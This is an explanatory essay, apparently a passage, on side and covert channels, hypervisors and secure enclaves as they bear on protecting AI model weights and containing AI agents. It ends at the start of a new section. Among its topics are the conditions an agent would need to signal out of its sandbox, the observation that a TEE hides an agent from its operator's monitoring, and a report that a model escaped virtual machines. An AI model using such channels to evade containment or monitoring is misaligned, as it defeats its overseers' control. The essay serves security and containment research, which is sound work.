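# Side channels and the limits of hardware isolation for AI systems

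## Virtual machines, secure enclaves and side channels explained

A virtual machine is a software computer that shares a physical machine with others and should be able to read only its own memory. AI developers use virtual machines to contain AI agents, which are models that run commands and use tools on their own. An agent works inside a virtual machine so that any damage it does stays there. Developers also rely on virtual machines for secrecy. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers who run models on rented servers want to keep the weights and their users' data from the servers' operators, so they use a processor feature called a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave.

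Side channels weaken the isolation that virtual machines and secure enclaves provide. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time an operation takes, that leaks information about another program's secrets. Attackers can infer those secrets without breaking any access rule, for example by measuring when their own program speeds up or slows down.

### How a hypervisor separates guests

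The host is the physical machine together with the privileged software that runs it. Each virtual machine on it is a guest, and the hypervisor is the host software that creates guests and keeps them apart, mainly by controlling memory addresses. A program refers to memory by number, and on a machine with guests the processor translates each number twice, first from the program's numbering to the guest's, then from the guest's numbering to actual positions in the memory chips. The guest's operating system controls the first translation and the hypervisor controls the second. As long as the hypervisor never points two guests at the same private memory, neither has an address that leads to the other's data. When a guest tries something that affects the whole machine, the processor suspends it and hands control to the hypervisor, which can carry out the request or refuse it.

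This arrangement protects guests from one another and the host from its guests, but it does not protect a guest from its host. The host traditionally has unlimited access to guest data, according to *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao). A cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can therefore read a language model's weights and its users' conversations in plaintext, whatever the application does to protect them, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026).

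### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that encrypts and guards a program's memory, even against the machine's operator. Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which appeared in 2015, protected selected parts of a single application. Newer designs protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, and this is called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Arm has a similar architecture. A company can move an existing service into a confidential virtual machine with little change, but it has to trust much more code than in the older design because the whole operating system is inside the protected area.

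In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) describes encrypting each guest's private memory with a separate key, which the hardware generates and software cannot read directly. A hypervisor that reads this memory gets only encrypted bytes. Encryption alone would not stop a host from overwriting the memory or restoring an old copy of an encrypted page, so SEV-SNP also keeps a table with an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory that guests may use. Each entry records who owns the page, and the processor refuses writes from anyone else. The goal is that a guest reading a private page always gets either the value it last wrote there or an error.

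Intel's TDX achieves much the same result differently, by placing a software module signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the guest. The module controls changes to the guest's private address table. When the guest stops running, the module saves the contents of the processor's registers, then wipes the registers before the hypervisor regains control.

Attestation lets a remote owner of model weights check that these protections are switched on. It is a signed report from the hardware identifying the software a TEE is running. On AMD's chips, a dedicated security processor computes a digital fingerprint of the guest's memory at launch. When the guest requests a report, the processor includes this fingerprint and signs the report with a key unique to the chip and its firmware version. The guest can also include a fingerprint of its own public key, so the owner knows which key to use to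 encrypt secrets for that guest. After verifying the report, the owner sends the secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk.

An attestation report establishes what software started, but not how it behaves. In *Airlock*, a design for containing agents, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software is still uncompromised.

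The host also decides when the guest runs and which physical memory it gets, usually carries its network and disk traffic, and can refuse to run it at all. Encryption does not cover the computation itself, because the processor works on decrypted data. It decrypts the guest's memory on the way into the chip, where the guest uses many of the same circuits as other software on the machine.

### Why shared hardware leaks

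Timing channels are possible because programs share parts of the processor and many operations have a fast path and a slow one, as Szefer (2018) explains in *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses*. Both are true of the cache, a small store of recently used data close to the processor's cores, the units that execute programs. The cache has several levels, and Szefer's rough figures for fetching data are one or two processor cycles from the first level, about ten from the second, tens from the third and hundreds from main memory. Several cores often share the largest level, so programs in different guests can push each other's data out of it.

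A hypothetical example shows how this can leak information. Anna and Ben are lawyers who use the same desk in an archive at different hours. The desk has ten slots. When either of them asks for a file, the clerk puts it in the slot that matches the last digit of its number and returns whatever was there to the basement. A file already on the desk takes five seconds to hand over, while one from the basement takes three minutes. Anna asks for ten of her own files, one for each slot, and leaves. Ben comes in, works on a single file and leaves. When Anna returns, she asks for her ten files again. Nine arrive in five seconds each, but the one for slot 7 takes three minutes. She has not opened any of Ben's files, and the archive has enforced its rules, but she now knows that his file number ends in 7. If only one of the cases Ben could be working on has such a number, she also knows which case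 it is.

In a processor, the slots are groups of positions in the cache, and the address of a piece of data determines its group. The waits are also far shorter. At three billion cycles a second, a 300-cycle delay lasts a ten-millionth of a second, but a program can still measure it by timing its own memory accesses.

An observer can learn the victim's secrets only if they affect the victim's behaviour. Some encryption programs carry out one sequence of operations when a bit of the key is 1 and another when it is 0, so a record of which operations ran reveals the key. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks, and Defenses in Cryptography* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces research on such leaks to 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher demonstrated them through timing.

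Programs share other hardware besides caches. Two programs running on the same core may both need the unit that multiplies numbers, and one of them has to wait. Paths to main memory get congested in the same way. The branch predictor, which predicts which way a program will go at its next "if", relies partly on the past branches of all the programs that use it, so one program's earlier branches can change another's speed.

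Designers keep these parts because the speed they add is worth the extra hardware. According to a figure Szefer cites, letting two programs share a core's execution units makes the chip only about 6% larger than a single-program design. Modern predictors are wrong fewer than two times per thousand instructions. Removing all differences in speed would require making every operation as slow as the slowest one.

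Processors also use prediction for speculative execution, which means running instructions before determining whether they are needed. This saves time when the prediction is right, and when it is wrong the processor discards the results and continues as if the instructions had never run. But those instructions may already have loaded data into the cache, and discarding their results does not restore the cache to its earlier state. If the instructions handled secret data, the changes they leave in the cache can depend on the secret.

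Most of these channels require co-location, meaning that two parties' programs run on the same physical machine, and some require the same core. Szefer found that reported leakage rates varied enormously for this reason. Idealised experiments reached hundreds of kilobits or even megabits per second, but an observer who cannot stay co-located with the victim for long may get far less.

### Unwilling victims and willing senders

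Anna learned about Ben's file against his will. If the two had wanted to talk but been forbidden to, they could have used the same desk to pass messages. Ben could have picked a file ending in 7 to mean one thing and a file ending in 3 to mean another. In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver who are forbidden to communicate use this same kind of signal on purpose.

The idea comes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to somebody else. The customer can stop the service from reading more than it needs. The confinement problem is the harder task of stopping it from passing on what it has legitimately received. The service could write the data into a file that the service's owner can read, or hide a few bits in the amount of the bill. It could open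 and close a file in a pattern while a second program tests whether the file is in use. It could also vary how hard it works the machine, so that a program running alongside can detect the slowdowns.

Lampson reserved "covert channel" for cases like the last one, where the signal travels through something not built to carry information. Later usage is broader and also covers his file trick. He saw that such a channel would be noisy and perhaps very slow, but that a suitable code would get a message through if the program had any effect on performance. To close the channel, the system would have to make the program's activity match a pattern set by the customer, by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Because this could take a lot of resources, he suggested only limiting how much the channel could carry when customers could tolerate some leakage.

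The difference between the two kinds of channel matters for defence. The developer of a victim program can rewrite it so that its timing no longer depends on its secrets, as AMD recommends for cryptographic code. That defence can't be relied on when a program leaks deliberately. Such a program can also repeat its message, correct errors and choose what is worth sending.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates Lampson's confinement problem for AI agents. Roman Yampolskiy had already extended it to AI in 2012. Lampson's fallback of limiting a channel's capacity controls how many bits escape, but not which ones. Nothing leads an ordinary program to leak one fragment of a customer's record rather than another, but an agent that shares some background knowledge with the receiver can use its few bits to send the most damaging fact, such as whether a person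 has a particular diagnosis. In the extreme case, one bit is enough. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the older reasoning still works where the harm is spread over many bits. Model weights seem to be such a case, since a handful of them is of little use to a thief. A low limit on the rate of leakage therefore protects a model much better than it protects a one-word answer.

### Patterns, contents, physical signals and plain bugs

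Most timing channels reveal which parts of memory a program touched, in what order, and how long it took. The observer then has to infer the secret from this pattern of activity. Even crude patterns can be informative. *Side-Channel Security* (Neela, 2025), a lecture at Graz University of Technology, describes research published in 2011 showing that a hypervisor can identify which applications a guest is running by counting how often the guest hands back control, and for what reasons.

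Other flaws expose the contents of memory, such as the actual bytes of a password or key. Speculative execution is the best-known source of these flaws. These leaks are more serious because an observer can obtain data even when the victim isn't using it in a way that reveals it, and careful programming by the victim may not help.

Hardware can leak information through physical signals. A chip draws more power for some operations than for others and gives off faint electromagnetic emissions, and the wires between processor and memory carry voltages that someone with the right instruments can record. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, groups timing leaks with leaks through power and emissions. Measuring the physical signals directly usually requires getting close to the hardware, whereas a timing attack needs only a program running in the right place.

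Unlike a side channel, an ordinary software bug in the hypervisor may let a guest take control of the host and read its data at full speed, without having to infer anything. TEEs have such bugs too. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), in which Google engineers examined Intel's design, reports conventional vulnerabilities and their fixes. These bugs are departures from the design and can be fixed, whereas many timing channels exist in hardware that is working as designed and therefore tend to persist from one generation of chips to the next.

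### The contained agent and the weight thief

Whether any of these leaks matters depends on who is attacking and from where. In security engineering, a threat model is a statement of which attackers and attacks a protection is meant to stop. The two jobs described earlier have nearly opposite threat models.

| | Contained agent (inside position) | Weight thief (outside position) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker is | Inside a guest | In control of the host, or in a neighbouring guest |
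| Trusted | The host and its hypervisor | The guest that holds the weights, and the processor |
| Main protection | The hypervisor | The TEE |
| Relevant leaks | Covert channels to an accomplice; side channels that expose the host or other guests | Side channels that expose the guest |

*Sandlock* (2026), a tool for confining agents on Linux, uses the operating system's own controls instead of a virtual machine. Its threat model assumes that the attacker's code may run inside the confined program and that the host's operating system is sound. It leaves side channels out of scope. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP covers attackers outside the virtual machine. It trusts the guest and presumes that the hypervisor, the attached devices and all other guests are malicious and may be working together.

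The weight thief who controls the host (a "hostile host") is much better placed to observe the victim than the agent is, because it can choose where the victim runs and what runs beside it, and can interrupt the victim at will. The agent has no control over its neighbours or the background noise.

Putting the agent in a TEE as well does not count as added containment, because a TEE shields whatever is inside it, including an agent that its operator does not trust. Neela notes that enclaves can conceal malicious code, because the host cannot inspect their memory or easily follow what they are doing.

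Some deployments must defend against both the agent and the host. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that both may be malicious and may collude, and they put the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The supervisor checks the agent's file and network traffic without passing it through the host. They acknowledge that the agent could still signal to the host through the timing of its remaining requests to emulated devices, or through competition for shared hardware.

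## What is claimed for hardware isolation of AI, and what the claims leave out

Companies that sell hardware isolation for AI usually claim that it restricts access. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that when an AI company's service runs on confidential virtual machines, the operating system, hypervisor and cloud operator cannot read the machines' memory. Google Cloud tells customers that only the attested server can decrypt their prompts. On containment, Docker's *Isolation layers* says that an agent in one of Docker's small virtual machines cannot access the host's processes, files or other resources outside set boundaries. All of these statements can be true while a side channel leaks the same information.

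### Confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out a design for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) inside a TEE. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company that works with AI developers. The design serves three parties who do not trust one another: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data and the company that runs the servers.

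The weights are stored encrypted in ordinary storage. A key service checks an attestation report, then releases the decryption key to a small program in the TEE. The program decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers requests. It contains no secrets of its own, so all three parties can audit its source code. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host and the network.

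Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a TEE disables debugging features such as counters, "making it impossible to monitor or alter execution", and they include protection against side-channel attacks in their account of hardware isolation. But they later list side-channel and physical attacks among the "systemic" risks, which anyone who builds on a TEE inherits, and they allow that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model. The earlier statements therefore describe what the hardware is meant to do.

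The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, states a more modest aim, which is that confidential computing should make access to a running program's data no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". Whether a particular leak defeats that aim depends on what the secret is worth. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a thief could spend a great deal on an attack and still profit.

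In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) call TEEs the only pragmatic solution for protecting language-model inference, after ruling out the alternatives. Watermarks can help a model's owner prove a theft afterwards, but they don't prevent it or keep users' prompts secret. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but it can make operations up to 10,000 times slower. Splitting the computation among several parties has similar practical problems. TEEs slow inference only modestly, though Chrapek and colleagues concede that TEEs lack the formal guarantees of the cryptographic methods.

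That concession matters for side channels because a processor running a TEE has to decrypt data to work on it, whereas a server that uses homomorphic encryption never holds decrypted data, so its timing can't reveal any. Eliminating the alternatives gives good reason to think TEEs are the best available option for large models, but it doesn't show how well they protect data from a host that measures timing.

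*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also argues that the same barrier protects the weights and users' queries, so stealing the weights would require breaking the protection that keeps the queries private. This is right for an attack that breaks the TEE open, but a slow leak would expose a prompt far sooner than the weights, because a 500-character prompt takes up about 4,000 bits and a one-terabyte model is two billion times larger.

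### Security levels for model weights

RAND, a research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts in security and AI and defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand. Only the top two levels involve TEEs.

| | Security Level 4 | Security Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise |
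| TEEs | Confidential computing, "when available" | Carried over from level 4 |
| Side channels | Protection of weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest electromagnetic leaks | Noise injection, time delays and similar measures; constant inference time |
| Data leaving the weight store | Hardware limits on the output rate | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Independent security layers | Four | Eight |

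The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though RAND judged it "not production-ready" in mid-2024. RAND also attached conditions, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise: the TEE must include protections against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there, and the developer must specify, audit and sign the TEE's code in advance.

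RAND's level 4 relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect against state-sponsored groups, but measures against timing leaks appear only at level 5, which RAND considered unachievable at the time. This ordering makes sense if most state-sponsored groups cannot carry out timing attacks on TEEs.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI developers, has since drafted a standard for the top level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and they list side-channel attacks among its methods. They place every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network zone inside a single building. The last barrier is a physical limit on the data that can leave this zone, rather than the TEE, and it should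 keep the weights in even if other measures fail. The limit works even if some side channels in the processors remain undiscovered, provided that the data has to leave through the limited connections. The draft standard also requires shielded racks and radio shielding to block signals that could leave by other routes.

### What the processor makers exclude

AMD's threat model excludes the attacks that RAND left to its top level. In February, AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) responded to an open-source toolkit for observing SEV-SNP guests from a malicious hypervisor. It classed all of the toolkit's side-channel techniques as "already known, documented, and out of scope". In May, AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) applied the same classification to attacks that use the features a host uses to divide cache space and memory bandwidth among its guests.

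Both bulletins leave the defense to software developers. AMD advises them to use constant-time algorithms, which take equally long whatever the secret is, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

AMD's threat model treats the hypervisor as malicious, so it covers the attacker in these studies and excludes only the method. AMD promises protection against a hypervisor that tries to read or overwrite a guest's private memory, but not against one that times the guest's activity.

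This leaves gaps in the claims for confidential inference. AMD says its Zen 5 processors have a feature that closes the leak through performance counters, which implies that a host could use those counters to monitor a TEE's execution on earlier models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to watch for newly disclosed vulnerabilities and install patches promptly, but neither AMD bulletin offers a patch.

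The bulletins also cast doubt on RAND's ordering. AMD credits the May findings to researchers at Graz University of Technology, the CISPA research centre and the Fraunhofer institutes, and anyone can download the February toolkit. If academic groups can carry out timing attacks on production hardware, state-sponsored groups presumably can too, at least for the kinds of secret these attacks reach.

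Intel took a similar position on SGX, its older enclave design, in a developer guide that made enclave programmers responsible for dealing with side channels. Nvidia makes most of the accelerators, or GPUs, used for large models. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on its Blackwell chips depends on a TEE in the accompanying central processor, so a weakness in that TEE could undermine the GPU's protection. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, according to VentureBeat. This encryption hides the traffic's contents but not necessarily its timing or volume.

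Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Vendors therefore do not promise what RAND's first condition for a TEE requires.

### The dispute over the exclusion

AMD's bulletins do little more than cite the published threat model, but there is a reasonable case for the exclusion. A cloud operator has to schedule guests, measure their use of the machine and stop one from starving another. The features in the May bulletin exist for these purposes, and a processor that hid all such information from the host would be hard to run as a shared server. The processor also cannot distinguish secret data from other data, whereas the author of an encryption library knows which data is secret and can make a few critical routines constant-time without slowing everything else on the machine. AMD has also closed individual leaks in newer hardware. Besides the change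 to performance counters, Zen 5 processors can hide a guest's encrypted memory from the host, which removes another source of clues.

Critics can answer that the advice to developers, to remove every memory access that depends on a secret, suits encryption libraries far better than whole virtual machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* lists as an advantage that developers no longer need to write custom software for a TEE. Following the advice would bring back much of that work.

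RAND lists constant inference time at level 5, which is the nearest equivalent of a constant-time algorithm for a language model. Applied strictly, it would make short answers take as long as long ones. Forough and colleagues count resistance to side channels among nine security goals for AI agents, but list leakage during text generation as an open problem.

Programmers have long known how to write constant-time encryption code, so the vendors have the better argument when the secret is an encryption key. But developers who are expected to fix leaks of users' conversations have no established way to do so, which favors the critics.

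The simplest neural networks multiply and add in the same order whatever their weights are, so a record of which operations ran reveals little about the weights. It may reveal the model's architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as essentially the order and layout of the operations. RAND considers architecture harder to secure than weights because it contains much less information and more employees need to know it. RAND's 2024 study did not cover architecture, but a later framework covers algorithmic insights, which RAND describes as compact and liable to leak through many channels.

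### Virtual machines as the wall around an agent

Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI system in an environment from which it cannot exchange unauthorised information with the outside, whether through legitimate or covert channels. By that definition, a virtual machine fails if an agent can signal through it, even if no agent can break out. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for hypervisors that could hold hostile AI systems, has a similarly broad aim. It combines hardware and software measures against side-channel leakage with physical fail-safes, such as electromechanically disconnecting network cables and flooding the data centre.

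Organisations that test agents claim less. In August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its tools for sandboxing, which means running untrusted commands in an isolated environment. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers, which share the host's operating-system kernel, for simpler tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. AISI classifies isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the agent can reach over the network. The host category covers escaping the sandbox or compromising the host, but a covert channel requires neither.

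The model runs outside the sandbox, which receives only its commands. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes on purpose. For SandboxEscapeBench, its March 2026 test of whether agents can break out of containers, AISI placed each container inside a hardened virtual machine, which has to hold any agent that escapes the container.

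METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, also uses small virtual machines. *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its testing platform, states that in one type of sandbox, an attacker who fully compromises the guest's kernel is still confined to the virtual machine. Sandboxes share physical machines, so normal use can place an attacker on the same machine as its target, as most timing channels require. None of the hardened options can give an agent a GPU, so an agent that needs one has to run in an ordinary container. METR warns that "isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", and recommends human approval of the agent's actions in high-risk tests.

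*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, explicitly excludes side channels in the processor. It assumes that a single operator runs untrusted code on its own infrastructure, and it cautions that operators with a different threat model need different evidence.

The exclusion is easier to justify here than in AMD's threat model. A covert channel needs a receiver, and an agent may have none on a machine that runs only one organisation's work. Ordinary bugs are also the more pressing problem. In August 2026, Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a model had escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine three times through software flaws. But the exclusion is harder to justify when several agents or customers share the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a form of insider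 threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to such models.

### Why a TEE does not contain an agent

Moving an agent's virtual machine into a TEE limits what the host can do to the agent without adding any protection for the host. The hypervisor keeps the agent out of other guests' memory with or without a TEE. Software inside the TEE runs as it would in any other virtual machine, which MIRI describes as a design goal. The agent can still run commands, use whatever network access it has and time its own memory accesses.

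The agent's operator can no longer attach a debugger or examine the virtual machine's memory from outside, where the agent can't interfere. The operator can still shut the machine down and record the traffic entering and leaving it, as METR does for some of its sandboxes, but that traffic may be encrypted too. A monitoring program inside the guest would have access to more, but an agent that took over the guest's operating system could tamper with the program.

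RAND's condition that the developer specify, audit and sign the TEE's code in advance also rules out most agents, because they write and run new code as they work, and nobody can audit that code before it is written. A program that only loads a model and answers requests can meet the condition. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the systems that hold the weights run only approved code inside the Weight Enclaves, and experiments conducted by AI models run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

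A TEE is still useful to an agent's users. Agents hold passwords and personal information, and a TEE can keep these from a cloud operator. Forough and colleagues address this problem, and they describe their scope as intentionally narrower than general work on agent safety. The Confidential Computing Consortium, in evidence to the UK government, accepts that isolating a running program does not address "logical poisoning". If a malicious document hijacks an agent inside a TEE, the hardware still shields the hijacked agent from the host.

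## Signals between virtual machines through shared caches and memory

Two guests on the same physical machine can slow each other down even though neither can read the other's memory. They push each other's data out of the shared cache, and they compete for the path to main memory and for the disk. A guest that measures these delays can tell when a neighbour is busy. If it can also work out which parts of the cache the neighbour used, and when, it may be able to infer what the neighbour is computing.

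Cloud providers have closed two of the most direct routes for these signals. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, report that providers no longer let different customers share identical pages of memory and generally don't run different customers on the same core at the same time. That leaves the last-level cache, the large cache that a processor's cores share.

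### What a neighbour can infer

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) provided early evidence from a public cloud in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*. On Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines, they showed that a guest could use cache activity to estimate how much traffic a neighbouring web server was receiving. On a laboratory machine resembling Amazon's, they also detected keystrokes in a neighbouring guest, missing 5% of them and registering a false one about every three seconds. The timing of keystrokes can help an attacker guess a password. The researchers did not recover any encryption keys. They considered this possible in principle but harder between virtual machines, partly because Amazon's hypervisor kept moving guests between cores.

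The host's software can create the same kind of signal. Operating systems keep recently read files in memory, in the page cache, so a second read is faster than the first. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, tested whether one isolated program could use this difference to detect another's reads. This worked between Docker containers, between containers in Google's gVisor sandbox, and between virtual machines whose disks were files on the host. By timing reads of a few database files, they could distinguish several kinds of activity on a neighbouring WordPress site. The signal largely disappeared when the virtual machines' disks bypassed the host's page cache. Two operators using the same hypervisor can therefore get different protection depending on a storage setting.

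### Getting onto the same machine

To spy on a particular victim, an attacker must first run a program on the same physical machine, which may be one of thousands in a large data centre. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues did this on EC2 in 40% of attempts, for a few dollars. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that co-location with a victim on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was still "surprisingly simple and cheap".

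Providers have since redesigned their networks, which defeats the older ways of locating a victim, and their data centres have grown. Many customers have also moved to "serverless" services, where the provider chooses which machines run their code and starts and stops copies as demand changes. An attacker using these services cannot choose a machine or count on staying on it.

Despite these changes, attackers can still place their programs on the same machines as a victim's. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, tested this on Google's serverless platform, Cloud Run, in three American data centres. They always shared a machine with at least one running copy of the victim's program. They reached all of the copies in one data centre, nearly all in the second, and between 61% and 90% in the third, depending on the victim's account. In the largest data centre, they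 counted at least 1,702 machines and occupied 904 at once for an estimated $23. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, also placed programs from different accounts on the same machine in Azure Functions, Microsoft's equivalent platform.

The Cloud Run study assumed the attacker could make the victim's service run by sending it requests, as anyone can with a public website. The attacker also needs a cloud account and permission to start hundreds of programs. These are easy for a thief to get, but an agent confined to a single guest doesn't have them.

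### Whether noise protects cloud customers

Even on the right machine, spying is difficult because other customers constantly use the same cache and a guest may shut down before the spy has learned anything. Zhao and colleagues cite an Amazon security paper that dismissed attacks through the last-level cache as impractical.

Their measurements on Cloud Run partly support Amazon's position. Background programs used any given part of the cache about 40 times as often as on a quiet laboratory machine, and this activity was no lower in the early morning. A spy program has to prepare before it can monitor a part of the cache. The best existing methods for doing this worked at least 97% of the time in the laboratory, but between 3% and 56% of the time on Cloud Run. Preparing to monitor the whole cache would have taken more than 14 hours, and Cloud Run stops a program after one hour at most.

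The researchers then developed noise-tolerant methods that cut the preparation to 2.4 minutes. They tested the complete attack on a program that produced digital signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and anyone who learns enough bits of several nonces can calculate the private signing key. The researchers tried 52 pairs of co-located containers and picked up a signal in 47. From those they recovered a median of 81% of each nonce's bits, with about 3% of the recovered bits wrong, in 19 seconds on average.

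The existing methods failed because of noise, but noise did not make the attack impractical. Keeping guests short-lived also offers little protection if the attack takes 19 seconds, though that figure excludes the time needed to achieve co-location.

The victim was easy to attack, however. It belonged to the researchers, they could trigger it at any time, and it ran an outdated version of the OpenSSL encryption library whose operations depended on the secret. Constant-time code, which AMD recommends, is meant to remove this dependence. The researchers also knew how the victim's software was laid out in memory. In a separate test without that knowledge, finding the right part of the cache took three minutes on average instead of six seconds, and succeeded 74% of the time instead of 94%.

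The attack was also between containers, and Cloud Run's default sandbox at the time did not use virtual machines. The attack is only indirect evidence about virtual machines, although a hypervisor's control of memory addresses does not by itself divide up the cache. Zhao and colleagues cite older but more direct evidence, a 2015 attack that extracted encryption keys on EC2 using techniques that no longer work on modern clouds.

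Providers still doubted that attackers could achieve co-location and overcome noise when the same team published a follow-up, *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), in the magazine *IEEE Micro*. According to Zhao's talk announcement, *Modern Clouds*, Google classed the attack as a critical-level bug, and its product team carried out a review.

Someone trying to steal a model could plausibly use a neighbouring virtual machine to steal an encryption key, which is only a few hundred or a few thousand bits long. None of these cloud studies extracted nearly as much data as a model's weights contain.

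### Why deliberate signalling is easier

In a side-channel attack, the spy has to find the small part of the cache that matters and observe it while the victim is using it. The victim won't repeat an operation because the spy missed it, and its programmers may have removed the leak. In a covert channel, the sender and receiver can agree in advance where and when to signal, and the sender can make the signal as strong as possible and resend anything that gets lost.

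In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues could not extract keys on EC2, but they could send messages between their own virtual machines. The rates were only about 0.2 bits per second through the cache, 0.006 through the memory path and 0.0005 through the disk, although they had not tried to optimise the memory and disk channels. Of 62 five-bit messages sent through the disk, 60 arrived intact.

Later channels were far faster. *The Spy in the Sandbox* (2015) cites a rate of 1.2 megabits per second between virtual machines for native code, which is compiled to run directly on the processor. In the paper's own experiment, the receiver was a web page, which picked up about 320 kilobits per second. The rate fell to about 8 kilobits per second when the browser ran inside a virtual machine.

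In 2017, researchers built a channel between Amazon virtual machines that was designed to work despite noise, and used it to run SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer (The Register, *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs*, 2017). *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) describes what appears to be the same channel as carrying tens of kilobytes per second in a realistic setting, with no observed errors after correction. That is at least several hundred thousand times as fast as the 2009 cache channel.

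Newer experiments have produced more such channels. Abudraham and colleagues built a simple one that passes bits through the page cache. Zhao and colleagues found that on Cloud Run, a receiver detected 84% to 91% of individual signals from a cooperating sender, and repeating the signals can make up for the loss. Programs on separate GPUs have signalled to each other through the host's memory at 20 to 50 bits per second, with at most 2% errors, according to *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026).

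The fastest laboratory rates are a poor guide to what a channel would achieve in a data centre. Fayolle and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on attacks of this kind. Of the papers for which resistance to noise was relevant, 37% had not tested it and another 26% had tested or reported it only in part. Papers also define "error rate" differently, so two channels with the same figure may not be equally reliable. The 2017 result deserves more weight than the 1.2-megabit one because its channel was designed for a noisy cloud and includes error correction.

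### What a contained agent would need

Ristenpart and colleagues did not consider covert channels a major threat in the clouds of 2009, because two cooperating programs could usually communicate over the network. They thought such channels would matter where a sandbox forbids communication. Similarly, an AI agent might need a covert channel if its network access is blocked or monitored, but not if it has open internet access.

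To signal out of its guest through shared hardware, such an agent would need four things.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does an ordinary agent sandbox supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Native code | Gives precise control over the use of the cache and memory | Usually, if the agent can write and run programs |
| A usable clock | The receiver has to measure very short delays, and the sender has to keep in step | Usually |
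| A shared machine | The two programs have to compete for the same hardware | Depends on the operator |
| A receiver outside | Somebody has to pick up the signal and pass it on | Not by itself |

Sandboxes meet the first two conditions because useful work often requires them. Cloud Run lets customers run arbitrary programs. Its gVisor sandbox hides some details of the host, such as the processor model listed in system files, but Zhao and colleagues found that programs inside it could still read the processor's high-precision counter. Their techniques for identifying a host from this counter also worked in lightweight virtual machines. An operator could limit an agent to slower, interpreted code, but this would probably reduce the channel's rate without closing it, since the web page inside a virtual machine still received 8 kilobits per second.

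The operator largely decides whether the machine is shared. METR's sandboxes share physical machines, but an operator can rent a whole machine instead. Shao and colleagues put the cheapest at $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, more than ten times the cost of the same work on a serverless platform. Renting a whole machine keeps other customers off it, but if the operator runs several of its own agents on it, they still share a cache.

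The hardest condition to meet is having a receiver on the same machine as the agent. An accomplice elsewhere in the cloud would first have to get onto that machine. The high success rates on Cloud Run do not directly apply here, because the attacker could call those victim services at will, while an agent's sandbox normally takes no requests from strangers. A second agent in a neighbouring guest would already be on the machine, but it could get a message out only if it had an outside connection that the first agent lacked.

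## Processor flaws that leak memory contents across virtual machines

Flaws in speculative execution can expose the contents of another virtual machine's memory on the same hardware, whereas leaks through shared caches reveal only its pattern of activity. Constant-time code offers little protection against these flaws.

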